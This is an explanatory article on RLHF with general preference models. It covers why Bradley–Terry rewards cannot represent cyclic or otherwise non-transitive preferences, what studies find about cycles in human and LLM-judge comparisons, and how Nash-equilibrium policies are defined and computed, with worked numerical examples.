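# Training a policy on pairwise preferences that may be non-transitive

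## What is a general preference model, and what can a single reward score not express?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to adjust a language model to what people want. People, or another model standing in for them, see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers convert many such comparisons into one number per answer, the reward, and train the model to give answers with high rewards. This conversion is sound only if the answers have a ranking. A general preference model instead estimates the probability that one answer beats the other for any two answers, without assuming that these probabilities fit a ranking.

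A prompt x is the text the model receives, either a single question or the dialogue so far, and a response y is what it produces. A policy π(y | x) is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. A judge compares two responses and can be a human annotator, a trained model, or a language model with suitable instructions. The preference function P(y ≻ y' | x) is the probability that the judge prefers y to y' on prompt x. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret this as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. The judge must choose one of the two, so P(y ≻ y' | x) and P(y' ≻ y | x) sum to 1, and a response compared with itself scores one half. The definition places no other constraints on P. Averaging P over the responses of two policies gives the win rate of one policy against the other.

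### The standard reward pipeline

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the usual procedure. Developers gather triples of a prompt, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. They then fit a reward r(x, y) under the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, according to the history in Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*:

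P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Fitting means choosing r to minimise the sum of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the data. This loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it.

In the last step the developers adjust the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

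Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The exact solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/τ) and rescales so that the total is 1 (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Workflow*). Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses that solution to train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still assumes the Bradley–Terry model.

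An example from Munos and colleagues has three responses with rewards 0, log 9 and log 2. Exponentiating the rewards gives strengths of 1, 9 and 2, and a response's probability of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the pair's total strength. So the second beats the first with probability 9/10, the third beats the first with probability 2/3, and the second beats the third with probability 9/11. If the reference policy picks all three equally often and τ is 1, the trained policy picks them with probabilities 1/12, 9/12 and 2/12. Halving τ squares the strengths, so the trained policy then picks the second response 94% of the time.

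Munos and colleagues use the same numbers to show that, even where Bradley–Terry holds exactly, one policy can have a higher average reward than another and still lose to it more often than not. If a constraint forces the policy to give the first response twice the probability of the second, mixing those two in the ratio 2 to 1 yields an average reward of about 0.73, while always choosing the third response yields 0.69. But the third response beats the mixture with probability 50/99. The mixture has the higher average because of one very strong response, and a reward can grow without limit while a probability of winning cannot exceed 1. A KL penalty can act as a softer version of such a constraint.

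### Why no reward fits a cycle

Suppose A beats B more than half the time, B beats C, and C beats A. The logistic function σ is increasing and equals one half at zero, so a reward r can represent the first preference only if r(A) > r(B). The other two require r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). No three numbers satisfy all three inequalities, since together they imply r(A) > r(A), so a bigger network or more data cannot help.

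Replacing the logistic function with another increasing curve doesn't help either. Fang and colleagues point out that all such models impose a strong form of transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. They also note that a full table of preferences among n responses has n(n−1)/2 free entries, whereas scores have only n−1 free parameters. For ten responses, the table has 45 free entries and the scores have 9 free parameters.

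Munos and colleagues give an example of cyclic preferences based on a classic dice puzzle. One policy picks a number uniformly from {2, 4, 9}, a second from {1, 6, 8} and a third from {3, 5, 7}, and the judge always prefers the larger number. The first policy wins five of the nine equally likely pairings against the second (2 and 4 each beat only 1, while 9 beats all three numbers). The second wins five of nine against the third (6 beats 3 and 5, while 8 beats all three), and the third wins five of nine against the first (3 beats 2, while 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4). The preferences therefore form a cycle in which each policy beats the next with probability 5/9.

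The dice show that one score per policy cannot predict which policy wins, even when the responses themselves have a ranking. Each set averages 5, so a reward equal to the number would give all three policies the same average score and miss the cycle. The cycle is only among policies; the individual numbers are still ordered, and a policy that always picked 9 would never lose.

Voters give a cycle among the responses. Munos and colleagues reuse the nine numbers as the scores that three people give to three responses, which amounts to these rankings:

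| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Voters 1 and 3 put A above B, voters 2 and 3 put B above C, and voters 1 and 2 put C above A. Each voter's own ranking is transitive, but a randomly chosen voter prefers A to B with probability 2/3, and the same is true of B over C and C over A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. It matters for language models because their training data combine the judgments of many annotators, though how often the combined judgments form cycles is an empirical question.

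Fitting software will still return a reward. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit to the three voters gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. In general, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Munos and colleagues add that, when both responses in each pair come from the same policy, this fit correctly recovers each response's average win rate against that policy, which voting theorists call a Borda score, even where the individual win rates are wrong. The reward therefore changes if the developers sample different responses for comparison, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A pairwise model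 with enough data and capacity doesn't depend on the sampling in this way, because its target for each pair is just the preference for that pair.

### Failures without a cycle

Bradley–Terry requires much more than the absence of cycles. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test, which adds up the log-odds of each comparison, log(P / (1 − P)), around a closed loop of responses. If the comparisons connect all the responses and no probability is 0 or 1, a Bradley–Terry reward exists exactly when every loop sums to zero. Under Bradley–Terry, each log-odds is a difference of two rewards, and these differences cancel around a loop. For the three voters, the sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.1.

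Xing also gives an example that fails the test without a majority cycle. At one setting of its scale, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time, so every majority agrees with the order A, B, C. But the log-odds around the loop sum to 2, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A, because B's 88% win rate over C raises its average. Optimizing strongly for that reward would push the policy towards B, even though B loses to A. Xing attributes patterns like this to uneven attention, where annotators miss some real differences because they are hard to spot, and the vote then stays near 50–50.

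Differences between groups of annotators can also make a single Bradley–Terry model fail. Suppose half the annotators follow Bradley–Terry with strengths 9, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other half cannot tell the responses apart. In the first group, A beats B with probability 3/4, B beats C with probability 3/4, and A beats C with probability 9/10. Averaging with the indifferent half gives 5/8, 5/8 and 7/10. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, the first two figures would imply that A beats C with probability 25/34, about 73.5%, but the true figure is 70%. No single reward can reproduce these probabilities, even though all the annotators who have a preference agree on the order. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a related result: when the population is a mixture of Bradley–Terry groups, the loss of any single reward has a lower bound that rises as the groups' average preferences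 spread apart. That bound measures the loss from treating different groups as one, but does not by itself show that the pooled preferences violate the Bradley–Terry formula.

Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry holds automatically if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two distributions. The reward is then the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the winning distribution to its probability under the losing one. Conversely, any preferences that fit Bradley–Terry could have come from such a dataset. Developers who synthesise comparisons with one "good" generator and one "bad" generator meet the condition by design. A close Bradley–Terry fit on such data therefore results from how the data was made, and is poor evidence that human preferences follow a ranking.

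### How a pairwise model works

A general preference model is usually a language model that takes both responses together as input. Munos and colleagues gave theirs a text and two summaries and instructed it to output 1 or 2 for the better summary. They converted one of the model's output values to a probability with the logistic function, and trained on 92,820 human comparisons with the cross-entropy loss −log P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x). Dong and colleagues labeled the responses A and B and trained the model to output the letter of the better one. The estimated preference for response A is p_A / (p_A + p_B), where p_A and p_B are the model's probabilities for the two letters.

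A model that reads both responses together seems to judge them somewhat more accurately than one that scores each alone. On summaries, Munos and colleagues measured a peak accuracy of about 78% for the pairwise model and 76% for a reward model of the same size. Dong and colleagues trained both kinds from Llama 3 8B on the same data and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners. The pairwise model scored 94.7% on reasoning, against 86.4% for the reward model, and the two were within two points of each other on chat and safety. Ye, Xiong and colleagues found a similar gap on reasoning with a smaller model, 80.7% against 74.2%, in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024). These results are not evidence of cycles, because accuracy on separate pairs cannot reveal one. The reasoning gap may arise simply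 because an error in a proof is easier to catch with another proof beside it. A pairwise model must also be run separately for every pair, which embedding models such as the one in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) are meant to avoid.

Unlike a reward model, a pairwise model can also give an answer that depends on which response comes first, so its probabilities for A beating B and B beating A may not sum to 1. The direction of this bias varies. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first response 60% of the time, while the researchers' own fine-tuned judge at first favoured the second. The bias can also be large. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a judge that scored 75.8 or 29.6 on one instruction-following test, depending on the order of the responses.

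Developers usually try to reduce this bias by shuffling the order of each pair during training. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) goes further, showing the model every pair in both orders and adding a penalty when the two judgments don't mirror each other. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that a policy in training readily exploits the remaining bias, so they run the judge in both orders and use the sign of the difference to pick the winner. Another option is to average the two judgments. If the judge gives y a 70% chance when y comes first, and gives y' a 45% chance (so y gets 55%) when y' comes first, the corrected preference for y is the mean of 70% and 55%, or 62.5%. Averaging makes the preferences for y and y' sum to 1, but takes twice as much compute. Anyone looking for cycles also needs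 this correction, because a judge that simply favours the first response will produce a cycle whenever A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A.

### Origins of the policy problem

The problem of choosing well from comparisons alone predates language models. Voting theorists studied it in elections without a clear winner. Computer scientists studied it in the dueling bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one won; Dong and colleagues trace that work to papers from 2007 and 2012. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how two groups independently proposed in 2011 that reinforcement learning use preferences in place of numerical rewards. The methods later applied to language models mostly went back to a scalar reward. Munos and colleagues, in a paper that first appeared in 2023,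 and Ye and colleagues in 2024 instead made the preference function the objective for a language model. Their target is the Nash policy, which, ignoring the KL penalty, wins at least half the time against every other policy. Ye and colleagues identify it with the "minimax winner" and "von Neumann winner" of earlier work.

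## Do real preference data contain cycles?

Real preference data contain cycles, but many apparent cycles are noise, and few remain after careful measurement. Cycles can arise in one person's repeated choices, in the pooled choices of many people, and in the verdicts of AI judges, and the causes differ in each case. Most of the recent measurements are of AI judges. Few data exist on the case closest to RLHF, in which many people compare the same good responses to the same prompt.

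### Cycles in votes and cycles in probabilities

A cycle matters for training when it lies in the preference function P itself. Datasets contain only votes, which can form a cycle even when P has none. If three responses are tied, so that every comparison is a coin flip, one vote on each pair gives eight equally likely outcomes. Two of these are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time. Even with a clear ranking, such as one given by Bradley–Terry strengths of 9, 3 and 1, one vote on each pair forms a cycle 11% of the time.

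Single votes are also weak evidence of a real cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 2/3 each, one vote per pair forms a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3, not far above the 1/4 for tied responses. With a majority of 25 independent votes on each pair, the real cycle appears 88% of the time, but tied responses still produce a cycle 25% of the time. Win rates distinguish the two cases, since they settle near 67% in the real cycle and near 50% for ties.

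The one-in-four figure is also a useful benchmark for larger sets. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) notes that when a judge compares every pair in a large set, at most about a quarter of the triples can be cyclic. Coin flips produce the same share on average, so a cycle rate of 12% is about half the rate expected from random choice.

### One person's choices

The classic evidence on individuals is Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. Tversky offered students pairs drawn from five gambles, whose chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. A student might ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but notice the larger difference between the two extremes and take the safer gamble. Together, these choices form a cycle. Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight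 who leaned towards this pattern, and had each of them judge every pair 20 times. He reported consistent intransitivity in most of the eight.

Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with a corrected test and found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight students. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalysed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that many of these data sets fit people whose preferences are transitive at every moment but change over time. They reasoned that any ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so for a person who moves between rankings, the probabilities of the three choices can add up to at most 2. A cycle in which each choice has probability 2/3 just meets that limit, but one with probabilities of 0.8 would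 exceed it.

Of the two reanalyses, the 1985 one bears more directly on training because it concerns the choice probabilities themselves. Training depends on those probabilities, whatever produced them, and a person who switches between sensible rankings can still produce a cycle in P. The 1985 result suggests that such cycles are hard to find, even among people selected for them and with gambles designed to produce them.

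Tversky's mechanism could still operate when people compare long answers. A reader may choose by style when the difference in accuracy is too small to notice, and by accuracy when it is obvious. In related work on benchmarks, *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters that rank language models, and finds widespread cycles among the models. Its criterion is lenient, however, since it counts a subject area as cyclic if any three of six measures produce even one cycle.

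### Pooled choices

Pooling people's preferences can create cycles even if each person is consistent, as the three-voter example in the previous section showed. If three voters each choose one of the six rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) give a majority cycle.

More options make a clear winner less likely. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study n responses and m labelers. They ask how often there is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to every other. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they prove that the probability shrinks in proportion to

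n^(−(m/⌈m/2⌉ − 1)),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three labelers this is 1/√n, so four times as many responses roughly halve the chance of a winner. With five it is n^(−2/3), and with any even number it is 1/n. Earlier proofs covered only the case in which all rankings are equally likely. May showed in 1971 that the probability falls at least as fast as 1/√n, and Sauermann established the exact rate for odd numbers of voters in 2022.

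Liu and colleagues also prove that, with three or more labelers, the probability of at least one cycle among n responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. They conclude that no reward model can fully capture human preferences. They require only that a reward order every pair as the majority does, which is less demanding than matching the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

Both theorems assume that every labeler has a strict ranking of all n responses, drawn at random from a Luce model, in which probabilities are proportional to positive weights. Equal weights make all rankings equally likely. The result on winners also requires the weights to stay within fixed bounds. This is a strong condition because it implies that the chance of any particular response being a labeler's first choice falls at least as fast as 1/n, which rules out a prompt with one correct answer that most people would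 put first. Halpern and colleagues point out that sampled responses cluster around a few substantive answers, with many paraphrases of each. Extra paraphrases add near-ties but few new positions for people to disagree about, so n is not simply the number of different texts a model can produce.

Real elections seem to produce far fewer cycles than random rankings do. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 review of published studies counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, about 9%, which may be too high because researchers have more reason to write about an election with a cycle. Researchers have found only a handful of cycles in several hundred American elections with ranked ballots, including one in a 2021 Minneapolis city council race. One explanation, which goes back to the economist Duncan Black, is that majority cycles cannot occur (with an odd number of voters) if voters can place the candidates along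 a single line, such as left to right, and each prefers candidates nearer to their own position. Elections also have few serious candidates, so they are an imperfect guide to a model with thousands of possible responses.

Preference datasets for language models seldom allow a direct check for cycles, and some rule them out by construction. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, drawn partly from a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts. That collection labels the comment with the higher score as the preferred one. Because the scores put comments in order, these labels cannot form a cycle, even if the readers' own preferences did.

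Evidence of disagreement is easier to find than evidence of cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) fitted a mixture of rankings to human answers from the Moral Machine, an experiment on whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. One ranking, which protects children and pregnant women, accounts for 59% of the comparisons. Another, which protects high-status and law-abiding people, accounts for 26%. Even disagreement this serious need not produce a cycle. If 59% of people always followed the first ranking, it would decide every majority vote, so the majority's preferences would be transitive.

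### AI judges

*Who can we trust?* (2026), a paper on combining several AI judges, describes inconsistent cycles as a pervasive problem in the judges' comparisons. Published rates of intransitivity range from zero to 23%, and much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers handle ties and response order.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models judge answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. The answers came from four sets of three models, and the judges saw each pair twice in each order, with the results averaged. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. Each article had four summaries, which form four triples, and they counted cycles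 only in triples where every verdict stayed the same when the order was reversed. Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on long answers, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) gives a rate for GPT-4o on Nectar, a set of ranked chatbot responses.

| Study | Judge | Method of counting | Intransitive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Near-ties count as ties | 4.0–8.5% |
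| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No ties | 0.2–2.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Near-ties count as ties | 20.9–22.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | No ties | 0.2–2.0% |
| *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* | GPT-4o | Average of graded verdicts | 2.0% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Transitivity violations | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 | Transitivity violations | 12.2% |
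| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | Transitivity violations | 15.3% |
| Zarei and colleagues | Four judges | Same winner in both orders for all three pairs | 0–1.7% |

Ties explain the largest gap in the table. Xu and colleagues treat any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. They count a violation if, for example, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This is not a cycle, and it can happen even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. If A beats B 52% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that A beats C 54% of the time, which is outside the tie band. When they drop the band, only strict cycles count as violations, and the rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo falls from over 20% to 2% or less.

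Order bias accounts for much of the rest. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders gave 17% to 44% fewer violations than showing each pair in one random order. With the three most closely matched models, 23 instructions still produced a strict cycle, and on 22 of those, changing the order had reversed at least one verdict. Of the 217 instructions where order made no difference, one produced a cycle.

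Zarei and colleagues found the same pattern with newer judges. Swapping the two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of forced choices, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Of the 800 triples for each judge and layout, only 117 to 365 had the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. Across all eight combinations of judge and layout, 13 of the 2,032 remaining triples (0.6%) were cycles, compared with about 25% if winners were chosen at random. Excluding the inconsistent triples probably understates the cycle rate, since it discards close calls, where cycles are most likely. Some of the samples are also small enough that finding no cycles, as in 117 triples, is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

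A judge that rarely produces cycles can still be a poor judge. One that always picks the longer answer will never produce a cycle (unless two answers have the same length). Xu and colleagues suspect something like this in GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose order bias affected more than 96% of instructions. Averaging the two orders left many preferences near 50%, and other fixed biases may then have decided the winner. When Pokharel and colleagues asked three small models to prioritise homeless households and emergency patients, the Llama model produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but never the most stable ranking from one run to the next.

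Asking the judge to reason first can make cycles more frequent. In the closely matched set, written reasoning raised GPT-4-Turbo's strict violations from 23 to 47, and also letting it declare ties raised them to 92. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also reports more intransitivity with reasoning, even though accuracy improved. Zarei and colleagues found that an "Equal" option alone increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings. When the judges assessed each criterion separately, adding both the "Equal" option and a written analysis cut disagreement by 44% to 65%.

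Some inconsistency remains after repeated queries. Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks: jokes, Moral Machine dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They repeated the queries in both orders and with four wordings, then tested strong stochastic transitivity, the condition from the previous section that any preference model with one score per item must meet. In every combination of model and task they report for this check, violations exceeded what sampling noise would produce, even with the wording and order fixed. The average excess ranged from almost nothing to about 9 percentage points.

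Strong stochastic transitivity can fail without any cycle, so these results don't show how often cycles occur. They do include at least one clear cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several coherent rankings, and in most cases mixtures of rankings predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking. But on factual questions, the different rankings reflect confusion. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, some rankings in the mixture placed Denver third by population among the 50 cities, while another placed it 41st. A policy trained on such a judge would encounter cycles that don't reflect anyone's values.

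### Consequences for training

If cycles are rare among good responses, most prompts have a single response that beats all the others, apart from exact ties. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* that the equilibrium of the preference game then puts all its probability on that response. A reward model that ranked it first would lead to the same policy. The main arguments for general preferences would then be that pairwise judges are more accurate and that Bradley–Terry rewards sometimes rank the wrong response first even without a cycle.

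If the best responses form a cycle, every response loses to some other, but a reward model still scores one of them highest. Which one can depend on the responses that developers happened to sample for comparison. Liu and colleagues show that, without a KL penalty or exact ties, the Nash policy would instead spread its probability over at least three responses. Cycles among poor responses matter much less, because a good policy avoids those responses.

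In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo's strict cycle rate was 0.2% when the three models differed widely in ability and 2.9% when they were close. When a policy trains on comparisons among its own responses, most of those comparisons are close, so real cycles are more likely and noise is also greatest. Measurements on answers of mixed quality may therefore miss the comparisons that matter for training such a policy.

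## What counts as the best policy when every response loses to some other?

When one response beats all the others, the obvious policy for that prompt is to give it every time. In a cycle there is no such response, and the criteria that voting theorists have proposed give different answers. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, test training algorithms on a game that makes the disagreement easy to see. It has one prompt and three possible responses, with these preferences:

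P(B ≻ A) = 0.9, P(C ≻ B) = 0.9, P(A ≻ C) = 0.8.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.467 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.533 |

### Counting wins and averaging them

No response here is a Condorcet winner, since A loses to B, B loses to C, and C loses to A. The Copeland criterion ranks responses by how many others they beat. Each of these beats one, so all three tie.

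The Borda criterion ranks responses by average win rate, so the size of each win matters too. With the three responses weighted equally, C comes first with 53.3%. Yet a developer whose model always answered C would lose 80% of comparisons to a competitor whose model always answered A, the response that comes last.

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) give an example with four options, in which two share the top score although one of them beats the other. A reward model has to break that tie, and they argue that in practice noise in the training data breaks it. The score they define is a Borda score because it adds up the sizes of the preferences, although they compare reward models to the Copeland criterion. The two criteria agree in their example only because every preference is either unanimous or an exact tie.

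The link between reward models and Borda scores has a short proof, which Halpern and colleagues set out. Suppose that both responses in each comparison come independently from the same distribution D, that data are unlimited, and that every response can have any reward. At the best Bradley–Terry fit, a small change to one response's reward r(y) cannot reduce the loss. Setting that derivative to zero gives, for every y,

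average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z),

where z is a response drawn from D. The right side is the Borda score of y. The left side is an increasing function of r(y), and it is the same function for every response. A higher Borda score therefore always goes with a higher reward.

For the three-response game with uniform sampling, solving these equations gives rewards of about −0.13 for A, 0 for B and 0.13 for C. The fitted model predicts that C beats A 57% of the time, but the true figure is 20%. The gaps between the rewards are small, but strong optimisation magnifies them. With a uniform reference policy and a KL penalty of τ = 0.05, the trained policy answers C 93% of the time, and a policy that always answers A would beat it in about 75% of comparisons.

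How the data is prepared can change this result. Developers often reduce several annotators' votes on a pair to one majority label before fitting. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then follows the Copeland criterion, which would give all three responses in this game the same reward. Real reward models share parameters between responses, so they can depart from either criterion. Halpern and colleagues describe linear reward models that rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second.

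### Optimising against a fixed opponent

A response's Borda score is its win rate against a policy that draws its responses from D. Any other policy μ could be the opponent instead. The objective is then to maximise P(π ≻ μ), the average win rate against μ of the responses that π gives. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so always giving the response with the highest win rate against μ is optimal, and a policy that mixes responses can do as well only if they all tie for that highest rate.

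| Opponent μ | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 90% | 20% | B |
| Always B | 10% | 50% | 90% | C |
| Always C | 80% | 10% | 50% | A |
| Equal mix | 46.7% | 50% | 53.3% | C |
| 60% A, 20% B, 20% C | 48% | 66% | 40% | B |

The last two rows show how a reward depends on the responses used for comparison. If the model that generates the comparison data favours A, the highest reward moves from C to B, and C drops from first place to last. Some methods explicitly use a fixed opponent. Munos and colleagues, for example, describe the original form of identity preference optimization (IPO) as optimising the preference function against one. Benchmarks can also use a fixed opponent. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard compares every model with a single baseline, which is different from testing whether a model performs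 well against all opponents.

If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward has the highest win rate against any opponent policy μ, so the best reply doesn't depend on the opponent. A ranking alone doesn't ensure this. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 51% of the time, and Y beats Z 90% of the time. The ranking is X, Y, Z, yet the best reply to a policy that always gives Z is Y. When preferences form a cycle, the developer's choice of a fixed opponent determines which response is best.

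### The max-min objective

Munos and colleagues let the opponent vary and assume the worst. Their objective is

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π' of P(π ≻ π') ].

For each policy π, the inner minimum is its win rate against its strongest opponent. The outer maximum selects the policy for which this win rate is highest. The win rate against a mixed opponent is an average of the win rates against single responses, so the strongest opponent can always be a single response, and only single responses need to be checked.

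In the three-response game, always answering A or always answering B guarantees a win rate of only 10%, and always answering C guarantees 20%. An equal mix of the three guarantees 46.7%, because its strongest opponent, C, beats it 53.3% of the time. A policy's exploitability is the amount by which its guaranteed win rate falls short of 50%, which is 30 percentage points for always answering C and 3.3 for the equal mix.

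The objective describes a game between two players who each choose a policy without seeing the other's choice. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues define the first player's payoff as P(π ≻ π') − 1/2. The second player's payoff is the negative of the first's, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, since the two players have the same options and swapping their policies swaps their payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy.

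### Why an equilibrium always exists

If response length is limited, a language model has a finite, though enormous, number of possible responses. A policy for one prompt is then a list of probabilities, and the win rate is linear in each player's list. The proof for such games takes four steps, and *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons* (Brandt, 2022) gives a compact version.

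1. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers every finite zero-sum game. It implies that the first player can guarantee the same win rate whether that player commits to a policy first or second. Call this win rate v. In symbols, max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π') equals min over π' of max over π of P(π ≻ π'), and both equal v.
2. Since P(π ≻ π') = 1 − P(π' ≻ π), the second expression equals 1 minus the max-min win rate with the players' names swapped. Names make no difference, so it equals 1 − v.
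3. Therefore v = 1 − v, and v is one half. Some policy π* reaches the maximum, so it wins at least half the time against every opponent.
4. If both players use π*, each wins exactly half the time. A player who switches to another policy π gets P(π ≻ π*) = 1 − P(π* ≻ π), which is at most one half. Neither gains by switching, so the pair (π*, π*) is an equilibrium.

These steps don't assume transitivity, but they do depend on policies being able to randomize. If a policy had to give the same response every time, the three-response game would have no equilibrium, because every response loses to another. Language models already sample their responses, so their policies are already random.

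The proof also assumes that any mixture of policies is itself an available policy. Swamy and colleagues state this assumption and use it to replace a distribution over policies with one averaged policy, which a neural network of fixed size may be unable to represent exactly. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues consider only policies whose responses the initial model could already produce, so the guarantee of one half covers only opponents built from those responses.

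With many prompts, the objective averages the win rate over them. If a policy can choose its responses to each prompt independently, solving each prompt's game separately also solves the whole game. A less flexible policy may have to lose on some prompts to win on others, so its guarantee applies only to the average win rate.

### Solving the three-response game

Let p_A, p_B and p_C be the policy's probabilities. It is easier to work with margins, meaning the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. B's margin over A is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, C's margin over B is also 0.8, and A's margin over C is 0.6. A policy that never loses on average needs a margin of at least zero against each response:

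- against A: 0.8 p_B − 0.6 p_C ≥ 0, so p_B ≥ ¾ p_C
- against B: 0.8 p_C − 0.8 p_A ≥ 0, so p_C ≥ p_A
- against C: 0.6 p_A − 0.8 p_B ≥ 0, so ¾ p_A ≥ p_B

Chained together, these give p_B ≥ ¾ p_C ≥ ¾ p_A ≥ p_B. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so every inequality in it is an equality. That leaves p_A = p_C and p_B = ¾ p_A, and since the probabilities sum to 1, the only solution is

p_A = 4/11, p_B = 3/11, p_C = 4/11.

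The policy wins with probability (4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2)/11 against A, (4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.9)/11 against B, and (4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.5)/11 against C. All three equal 5.5/11, so every opponent, mixed or not, wins exactly half the time against this policy.

The same argument works for any cycle of three, so each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A response's weight therefore depends on a comparison that doesn't involve it, which can have odd results. Suppose B improves and now beats A every time. The margins become 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the policy becomes 1/3 A, 1/4 B and 5/12 C. B's share falls from 27% to 25% although B got better. A mixture containing A is now more vulnerable to B, so the policy gives more weight to C, which beats B. Brandt lists a weaker guarantee that holds in general. When one response improves against another,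 its probability relative to the other never falls. Here the ratio of B to A stays at 3 to 4.

In larger games, the Nash policy may give some responses probability zero. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) states that any response with positive probability ties with the Nash policy at exactly one half, which helps to identify those responses. The policy's win rate against itself is one half, and this is the weighted average of its win rates against its own responses. None of those can be below one half, so all must equal it. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds the Nash policy in polynomial time if someone can write down the whole table of preferences.

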